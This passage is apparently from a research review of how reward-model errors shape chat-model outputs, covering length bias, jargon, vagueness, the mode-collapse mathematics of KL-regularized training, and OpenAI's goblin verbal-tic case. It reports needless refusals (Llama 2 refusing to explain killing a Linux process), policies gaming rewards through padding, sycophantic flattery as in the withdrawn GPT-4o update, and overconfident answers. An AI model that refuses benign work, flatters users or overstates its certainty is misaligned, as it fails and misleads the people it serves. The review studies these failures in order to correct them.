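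The length-only runs replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward at a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD) and lower rewards to shorter or longer answers. Language models simulating human annotators then compared the resulting answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. The win rates were within two points of those from the learned reward, which suggests that the learned reward models had captured little beyond length.

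However, the simulated annotators responded to more than length. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the longest, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from the length-only runs. Training for length must therefore have changed something else, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target. Without the penalty, the win rates of the length-only runs fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

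On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length-only reward wrote answers averaging 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons with the starting model. The policy trained on the learned reward wrote answers averaging 230 tokens and won 58%. Nearly doubling the length came with at most a small gain, which suggests the answers were longer than they needed to be, although the researchers did not compare the two policies directly.

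One of their examples shows why the extra length is hard to judge, because PPO both corrected the answer and padded it. The question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, but it also went through the other options in a long paragraph and got some of the physics wrong.

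### What the interventions changed

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop outputs from growing longer during PPO by raising the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, discarding long samples or subtracting points for length. On WebGPT, the interventions that trained successfully cut the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, which was still above the starting length. All of them reduced the reward, and none beat standard PPO in the simulated comparisons. Discarding or penalizing long answers often prevented the reward from rising at all.

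The researchers learned more by changing the reward model's training data. They balanced the comparisons so that, for any given difference in length, the longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. At least on Stack, then, better answers did not require the growth in length. On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data no longer favoured longer answers overall.

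A second change to the data added comparisons between an answer to the prompt and an answer to a different prompt, with the relevant answer marked as better. The correlation between reward and length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy did not fall on any of the three. Reward models could therefore predict the preferences equally well while relying less on length.

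The researchers also tracked the reward model's confidence over several passes through the data. In most comparisons, it continued to give the two answers nearly equal odds of being preferred. When it was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, including in most of the cases where it was confidently wrong. The researchers suggest that a small number of easy, length-biased examples dominated training.

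Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, and refusals are short and usually harmless. The model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO did not make answers longer.

### Length under DPO

The DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues add evidence on when models rely on length. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is proportional to log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The researchers fitted a straight line predicting this quantity from the number of tokens, and measured how much of the variation it explained. Length explained the most variation for the smallest model, and at every model size it explained more when the KL budget was smaller. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget will rely on the simplest features that distinguish good answers from bad ones.

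The effect of the KL budget complicates the overoptimization account. If length explains most at small budgets, it is among the first things to change, when win rates may still be rising and overoptimization has not begun. (The fit measures length's share of the change, so answers may go on getting longer at larger budgets while other changes catch up.)

Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. The correction improved the length-adjusted win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, and the decline may even have been worse. Length was therefore not the only error the model exploited.

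### Length bias in newer reward models and judges

The bias toward longer answers has changed since 2023, and in some reward models it has reversed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer at about 477 words. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, padded or not. The oldest model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but did well when it was padded, so it was rewarding the padding. Several newer models were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers had curated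 to remove the preference for length.

They also measured the correlation between reward and length among 64 answers to the same prompt. On general instructions, its magnitude averaged 0.10 across the five models, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues reported, although the prompts and the answering models were different.

A correction that appears to work when results are pooled over all prompts can fail within individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that reduced the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, the four newer reward models all ended with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. Best-of-n and PPO choose among answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that affects the policy.

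Other results also vary with the task. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) found that scores from ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, fell as five-sentence stories got longer. But in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, a 2026 paper on length control in reinforcement learning, training on quality alone produced substantially longer answers than training with length control.

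The evidence from language models that act as judges is similarly mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them on the MT-Bench conversation benchmark and found a verbosity bias of at most 0.010, but cautions against assuming the same for other tasks or instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effect of length more directly. In 50 pairs, the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. In other pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one. Three judges responded to completeness, recognizing the complete answers 88% to 100% of the time, but also to length itself, favouring the padded answers with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44.

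### Whether the preference for length is an error

Raters often choose longer answers. In about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, Zhang and colleagues found that the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. They acknowledge that some format biases may be intrinsic to human preference. If so, some of the drift towards long answers reflects raters' actual preferences.

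Much of the lengthening could faithfully reflect the preference data. On WebGPT, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.23. Singhal and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.04. If the gap were a fixed bonus for being the longer of two answers, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300, even with no estimation error in the reward model. The amount of lengthening therefore cannot show that the reward model was wrong.

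The high correlation between reward and length cannot show it either. If length were the only thing WebGPT's raters agreed on and their votes were otherwise random, an accurate reward would correlate perfectly with length, even though longer answers won only 55.7% of comparisons.

Defenders of the error account can reply that longer answers may win votes because they contain more information, rather than because they are long. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that split judges' win rates into a part independent of length and a part that depends on how much information an answer contains. The analysis attributed the advantage of longer answers mainly to the additional information. A reward model that used length as a shortcut for information would score padding too highly, and padding is what a policy can produce most easily.

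The results on Stack and the tests by Fein and colleagues support this reply. On Stack, a policy trained with a reward model that had almost no preference for length wrote shorter answers and won more comparisons. In the mathematics test, padding changed which answer the reward model chose without changing correctness. The WebGPT result is less clear, because the reward model there predicted little better than chance when length could not help it.

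Human judgements at controlled length would distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could show raters and the reward model the same pairs, some with padding added and others with real information added. It would be an estimation error if only the reward model scored the padding higher. If raters favoured the padding equally, any remaining fault would be a specification error. The padding test in *Judging the Judges* has the right design, but its published results measure the biases of language models, so they cannot show what human raters want.

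Length-controlled win rates are a weaker substitute. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* describes the version used with the Arena-Hard benchmark, which adds the relative length of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula and fits its effect along with each model's quality. This removes the entire association between length and winning, including any part that arises because longer answers are more informative.

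An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows the danger of treating all length as error. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a current reward model and subtracted points for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on factual questions with free-form answers fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Because the model also expressed more confidence, the researchers conclude that optimization shifted from length to another feature. Accuracy may instead have fallen because some of the missing tokens were useful. Methods such as ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model, also have to distinguish useful length from padding.

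### Longer or less varied?

Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Rafailov and colleagues measured variety, so they did not show that the longer answers were less varied. Their results show that optimization can push answers to many prompts in one direction, but not that the answers came to contain the same ideas or even became more uniform in length.

A length bonus can make answers longer without making their lengths more uniform. Suppose answer lengths under an accurate reward follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the reward model adds w points per token. The optimal policy's average length rises by w·s²/β, but its standard deviation remains s. With a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a bonus of 0.1 points per 100 tokens and a β of 0.05, the whole distribution shifts up by 50 tokens. Lengths would become more uniform if many answers reached a maximum length.

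Length also distorts measurements of variety. Deshpande and colleagues point out that many diversity metrics share the bias of distinct n-grams towards short outputs. One of these metrics divides the number of different words by the total number of words. If a 100-word answer uses 70 different words and a 200-word answer uses 110, they score 0.70 and 0.55, although the second has the larger vocabulary. A comparison between a base model's short answers and a chat model's long ones could therefore show a loss of variety that comes partly from the metric. In training, selecting outputs for diversity can favour short ones. When Deshpande and colleagues applied an earlier method that selects stories for high diversity, the chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. In their own method, they kept the lengths of chosen and rejected stories within five words of each other,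 and they proposed a diversity score that adjusts for length.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, measured the total entropy of a model's output, which combines uncertainty about its length and its content. Fine-tuning generally reduced this entropy, by amounts that depended heavily on the task. In base models, longer outputs tended to have less entropy per token, while in fine-tuned models the relationship was usually more positive. After controlling for length, task and model family, they also found that entropy per token was almost three times as strongly correlated with variety of meaning in fine-tuned models as in base models. Because the fine-tuning included stages without a reward model, these results are weak evidence about the effect of reward errors. But they are a reason not to treat a chat model's longer answers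 as evidence that their content has narrowed.

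## Hedging, flattery and stock phrases as products of reward errors

Users of chat models complain about flattery, needless jargon, vague answers and stock phrases as well as length. On the error account, these habits arise, as padding does, because reward models score some features more highly than people do. The most direct evidence is in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave the same pairs of answers to reward models and human raters.

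### The same pairs, judged by reward models and by people

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature and leave the rest alone. But rewriting can make other, unintended changes, and a reward model's score might reflect those instead. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the altered answer to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites.

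Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Each sycophancy question expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs.

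The last two columns of the table show what happened when the researchers later retrained the reward models to correct each bias.

| Feature | Reward models choosing the answer with more of it | People choosing it | Change in the reward models' share after retraining | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | −10.0 points | +4.7 points |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 points | −3.4 points |
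| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 points | −17.0 points |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50% | −7.9 points | +3.8 points |

The length result bears on the question the PPO experiments left open. When the extra words added little, people chose the longer answer only a third of the time, while the reward models scored it higher in 60% of pairs. By contrast, people favoured lists as much as the reward models did, so an accurate reward would push a policy towards lists just as strongly.

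On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random. Similar overall rates did not mean similar judgements on individual pairs. People and reward models chose the sycophantic answer about equally often, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. Judges choosing independently at the rates in the table would disagree on about 48% of those pairs, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which uses of jargon people would accept.

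The vagueness result is less secure because the questions needed expertise and the researchers judged the answers themselves. In the example they print, the vague answer is also set out as labelled points, so some of the preference for vagueness could be a preference for structure. More generally, part of the gap between people and reward models may be a difference between two groups of people. The raters for the other four features were crowd workers in the United States and Britain, whereas the reward models had learned from existing collections of comparisons.

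### Tracing the biases to the training data

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its examples. When only one of the two answers had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

Jargon is the clearest case of a learned shortcut. Raters slightly favoured it in the training data, probably because answers with technical terms were often better informed. In controlled pairs, where little else differed, people rejected it about four times in five. The shortcut explanation works less well for length, vagueness and sycophancy, because raters' choices correlated with these features about equally in the training data and the controlled pairs. Reward models may have learned to favour vague answers because of some other feature that tends to accompany them.

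To repair the reward models, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models on the new pairs, with the original winner still marked as better. Using 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced the average gap between the reward models' rates and people's from 20.5 points to 10.0. Average disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

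The fall in disagreement was clearly larger than sampling error only for jargon and vagueness. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement may have risen. The reward models had not been overvaluing those two features, but training on the new pairs lowered their scores for these features anyway. A developer using this method therefore first needs human judgements to identify which preferences are errors. In a joint repair of three features, the reward models' preference for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human rate, but they still chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time.

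Bharadwaj and colleagues found errors in the reward models that a policy could exploit, but they did not train a chat model against either version of those models. Their results therefore don't show how much a policy would exploit the errors or how much variety it would lose.

### Flattery

The reward models preferred sycophantic answers about as much as people did, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the preference. Language models acting as judges, however, chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people. Developers who replace human raters with such judges may therefore add a bias that the raters did not have.

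Fein and colleagues tested a narrower form of sycophancy in their five reward models. They picked questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a user's suggested answer to the question. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. The old DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but a much newer model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. When the suggestion was right, the models favored it in 60% to nearly 100% of cases.

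Fein and colleagues tried to remove these failures by finding the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponded to agreement with the user and subtracting it. This could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without causing other problems, such as less agreement with right ones. But they measured the reward models against correct answers and did not ask raters to judge the same pairs. If raters also give in to a confident user, a reward model that does the same reflects their judgments accurately.

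The best-known case of flattery in a deployed model had a similar origin. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model validate almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it. According to Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, which draws on OpenAI's own account, the update included a reward model built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the main rewards. The new version did well in offline tests, and users preferred it in side-by-side trials. Only some expert testers reported that it "felt off". If users did prefer the flattering version in the moment, the fault was mainly a specification error, because even a perfectly accurate model of their ratings would have encouraged the same behaviour.

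### The goblin case

Outsiders can test a reward model, but they rarely see what a particular reward did to a commercial chat model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors.

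The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference.

To find out whether training had increased mentions of goblins and gremlins, OpenAI compared answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned either creature with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

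That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred to answers written without the instructions. Supervised fine-tuning may then have strengthened it, because developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as training examples, and the model can learn to imitate its own tics. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

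OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which told Codex never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

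This is unusually good evidence that a reward can spread a stock expression through a deployed model, including to prompts where the reward never applied. It also shows why a habit is hard to attribute to one training stage, since a habit that began with a reward can reach the next model through supervised fine-tuning. Some of the causal steps are still inferred. OpenAI does not say how much higher the creature answers scored or describe training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which would be the direct test.

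It is also unclear what kind of error this was. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and a goblin metaphor is playful, so each score may have been reasonable on its own. The problem was repetition, and a reward that scores one answer at a time does not account for the same joke appearing in thousands of others.

The report also does not show that ChatGPT's answers became less varied overall, because OpenAI counted only a few words. The goblin metaphors could have replaced a wide range of other metaphors, which would have narrowed the imagery. They could also have appeared in answers that would otherwise have had no metaphor, which would have been irritating but left everything else about the answers as varied as before.

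### Overused words

The stock phrases of early chat models included "As an AI language model…" and "Certainly!", which Lambert lists among the signs of an overoptimized model, along with repetition, hedging and excessive apology. Reward models may encourage some of these directly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that reward models can prefer.

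"Delve" is the most closely studied of these expressions. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. The frequency of "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words. They found no evidence that the 21 words were unusually common in the kinds of text that models train on. They also found no support for a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria.

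They then compared two versions of Llama 2. Abstracts written by ChatGPT were clearly more predictable to the chat version than abstracts written by people, while the two were about equally predictable to the base version. This suggests that post-training is responsible, but the chat version had been through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects. An experiment with 201 participants in India was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because the word was already notorious.

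*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), a second study, used a better design. The base and chat versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model each continued 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the chat model's, while "underscore" appeared 4.3 and 124.9 times. Juzek and Ward then made 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and similar length, in which one abstract contained many more of the words the chat model overused. To imitate the workforce that labels data for AI companies, they recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to compare the abstracts. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the overused words.

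Even this small preference is uncertain. The result is significant in the researchers' main test, which treats every rating as independent. A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, gives the same estimate, but it tests whether the share differs from zero when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an even split is within the margin of error.

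If the preference is real, it supports an explanation other than reward error, because optimizing an accurate reward would also amplify a small majority preference. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality. That would be a specification error, since the same people might not want those words in everything they read. The study did not test any reward models.

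### A stock construction

Stock expressions also include sentence patterns such as "it's not X, it's Y", which many readers regard as a mark of machine writing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says human feedback is probably the decisive cause of this pattern, followed by the large amount of marketing copy on the web, but acknowledges that it is extrapolating from research on single words.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y". Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as a collection of human writing did. Most uses were grammatical and accurate, but 52.8% of the 307 that the researchers classified were unnecessary because the context gave no reason to reject X, the answer had already rejected it, or the sentence did not really correct anything. One model wrote that Lionel Messi's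 World Cup title was special "not because he finally won", although nobody had said that it was. The human texts contained only 33 usable examples, a third of which were also unnecessary.

The researchers then reversed the order, turning "not X, but Y" into "Y, not X". The two versions make the same claim, so a reward model should score them about equally. For unnecessary uses, three of the five reward models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of untied comparisons. Another favored the original less strongly, and one favored the reversed order. The same three still scored the original higher 73% to 78% of the time among pairs that a separate model had rated equal in general quality.

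Two language models acting as judges also scored the original higher, one of them only slightly. Neither gave the construction a larger advantage when the context called for it than when nothing in the context raised X. A human editor would object to the Messi sentence but keep the same construction in a sentence that corrected a real mistake, and a model could not learn that difference from the judges' scores.

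It remains uncertain whether these preferences are errors in the reward models. Peng and colleagues did not ask people to choose between the two orders. In two public sets of comparisons, the winning answers contained the construction more often than the losing ones, by 14.7% in one set and 26.5% in the other, so the reward models may have learned a preference that is present in the data.

The evidence from training is also mixed. In five families of open models, the construction became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, and rose again after DPO in the two families where the researchers could check. Yet ten of the twelve open models used it less than the human writers did. Commercial models are the ones that use it heavily, and their training data and rewards are not public.

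Reward models may also respond to overall writing style rather than single phrases. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of ten language models, and compared this with the rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some pairings of a reward model and a language model reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Where the correlation is positive, a policy could raise its score by sounding more like that language model.

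### Vagueness, doubt and disclaimers

"Hedging" covers several behaviours that rewards can affect in opposite ways. One is vagueness, which means making claims too broad to be clearly wrong. Another is calibrated doubt, which shows the reader how far to trust a specific claim, so answers that begin "I'm not sure" should be wrong more often than answers that don't. A third is the disclaimer, a standard warning that a model adds regardless of what the answer says.

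The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague answers, but those that Fein and colleagues tested penalised stated doubt. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer stated with doubt. When only the correct answer expressed doubt, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

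This confirms an older finding from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), which reported that every reward model it tested favoured answers that claimed high confidence, though to different degrees. Reward models may treat doubt differently when it is expressed as a number. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined a single reward model and listed quantified uncertainty among six patterns that a policy might exploit.

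Human raters seem to share the dislike of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the comparisons used to train chat models and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. This bias matters because expressions of doubt were useful to participants in the paper's other experiments. Participants saw the opening words of an answer to a hard trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on confident openings and plain statements nearly 90% of the time, but when the opening expressed doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

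In a longer version of the game, participants earned points for relying on correct answers and lost points for relying on wrong ones. Five confidently wrong answers among the first 20 questions lowered their scores, which stayed lower even after the system's confidence became reliable. People who rate answers lower for expressing doubt may therefore be worse off when they use the resulting model. The reward model's penalty for doubt is at least partly a specification error, although Fein and colleagues' results could also include estimation error. Nobody has given both groups the same pairs of hedged and unhedged answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for vagueness.

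The chat models of 2023 behaved as one would expect from such rewards. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine of them. Without special instructions, the models mentioned their confidence in only about 5% of answers. When asked to express it, they expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of their confident answers were wrong. If a reward also favours vagueness, a policy can score higher by making broader claims and admitting less doubt about them. A reader might call the result hedging, even though phrases such as "I'm not sure" would become less common.

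Disclaimers are harder to connect to reward errors. Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues tested them. The closest comparison is needless refusals, such as the refusal by a 2023 version of Llama 2 to explain how to kill a Linux process. Lambert attributes such refusals mostly to an overly cautious period of development, when safety was one of the few things developers could reliably steer with RLHF. Disclaimers may have had the same origin. If raters were following instructions to reward caution, a reward model that favoured standard warnings had learned what its developers asked for.

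## The view that optimizing any reward correctly narrows outputs

Some habits that critics blame on reward errors, such as using lists and avoiding stated doubt, match what raters prefer, so an accurate reward model would encourage them too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that the usual training objective often has a concentrated solution even with high-quality data, unlimited computing power and perfect optimization. If so, a policy whose answers have collapsed onto one type may have optimized its objective correctly.

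### The odds between two answers

The best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the ratio of any two. Taking logarithms gives

log(π\*(A) / π\*(B)) = log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

The first term on the right is the reference policy's own leaning towards A. The second is the reward gap, magnified by 1/β.

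Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, so the first term is zero, and A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds in favour of A are e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43 to 1. The odds fall to about 22,000 to 1 at a β of 0.01 and 2.7 to 1 at 0.1. The researchers checked the pattern in a simulation with 100 possible answers and 3,000 training steps. The policy collapsed onto the highest-reward answer at low β, while at high β it covered the good answers better but also gave more probability to bad ones.

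If A and B have equal rewards, the second term vanishes, and their odds stay the same as under the reference policy for any β. This is normally the case for correct answers under verifiable rewards, where every correct answer gets 1 and every wrong one gets 0. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare method 2% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. If training removes all the wrong answers, the shares become 93.75% and 6.25%. The rare method becomes about three times as frequent, but the common method is still used 15 times as often.

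GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they call a solution "multimodal" only if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, the reference policy in the example was not multimodal either. Equal rewards therefore explain why training does not create variety among correct answers, but not why the optimal policy would have less of it than the reference policy.

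When the two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, which one is more likely depends on β. In the paper's example, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference policy. The other has a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log probability, 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At a β of 0.15, the lower-reward answer is 1.3 times as likely as the other. At 0.1, the higher-reward answer is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is over 10 billion times as likely.

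A learned reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score, so when β is very small, one answer in nearly any pair will become much more likely than the other. The formula magnifies score gaps whether they are real or mistaken, so it is evidence against reward-model error as the cause of narrowing only where raters would endorse the gap.

### An older reading of the same formula

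The formula for the optimal policy predates this debate. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak (2022) argued that fine-tuning a language model is best seen as approximating a target distribution fixed in advance. In this view, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

On this reading, raising exp(r) to the power 1/β counts the same evidence 1/β times, so a small β narrows outputs in a way that resembles overconfident inference from sound evidence. At a β of 0.01, for example, the policy becomes as confident as if 100 independent observations, each as strong as the original reward gap, had all favoured the same answer.

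GX-Chen and colleagues examine the shape of the target distribution, π\*. For any policy π, the training objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π\*), so maximizing it moves π towards π\*. If π\* is concentrated, a better optimizer only brings the policy closer to it.

### Why reversing the KL penalty does not solve the problem

The standard penalty, reverse KL, is an average over the trained policy's answers. Forward KL instead averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's answers, so it heavily penalizes a policy that almost never gives an answer the reference policy often gives. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering", and some researchers have switched to forward KL to try to keep more variety.

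GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the labels "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL come from fitting distributions that are too simple for their targets. A single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks. Under reverse KL it settles on one peak, and under forward KL it stretches over both. A flexible enough model can match both peaks under either divergence, so whether its outputs are narrow depends on the target, which the reward helps determine.

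With a forward penalty, the optimum (as long as no answer outside the reference policy's range earns a higher reward) is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, so rare correct answers stay rare. The next table applies both formulas to two answers that start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1.

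| β | Odds for the better answer, reverse KL | Odds for the better answer, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

With the forward penalty, the odds no longer grow exponentially, so outputs narrow much less sharply at small β. But at a β of 0.001, the better answer still gets 99.5% of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for rewards in general, the forward-penalized objective does not have the gradient of a forward KL divergence towards any fixed target, so developers cannot assume it is mass-covering.

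The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), is more careful on this point. The 2025 abstract said that coverage depends primarily on factors other than the direction of the KL. The 2026 abstract says that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly determine the target. It still concludes that both KL directions tend to concentrate the target on one high-reward region under common settings.

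Others think the choice of penalty matters more. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL, and that choosing the right divergence can make reasoning models' outputs more diverse. The table is consistent with both positions. Changing the penalty can reduce concentration by many orders of magnitude, but it cannot make a rare correct answer as likely as a common one when their rewards are equal.

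### How collapse develops during training

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study how training moves a policy toward the optimum, and they trace collapse to maximizing expected reward. Expected reward weights each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so a common outcome gets a larger update than a rare one with the same reward.

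They analyse a policy that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes. Each outcome i has a number z_i, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_i. The advantage a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the policy's current average reward. When training follows the gradient of expected reward in very small steps, each logit changes at the rate p_i · a_i, which gives

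d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

(The paper's abstract gives a different rate, proportional to the difference in reward. That rate would hold under another update rule, the natural policy gradient, which leaves equally rewarded outcomes at their starting odds.)

Suppose a policy gives two correct answers 30% and 20% of the time and a wrong answer the other 50%, with rewards of 1 and 0. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, but their logits rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. The more likely answer gains probability faster, so its updates grow relative to the other's. Solving the equation for this case shows the odds between the two correct answers growing from 1.5 to 1 at the start to 4.8 to 1 when the error rate has fallen to 1%, and to about 13 to 1 at 0.1%. The KL-penalized optimum would keep these odds at 1.5 to 1.

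This feedback occurs only when some outcomes earn less reward than others. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes, so the drift slows as errors become rare. When rewards differ, an outcome's early lead can also reverse, because its advantage turns negative once the average reward rises above that outcome's reward.

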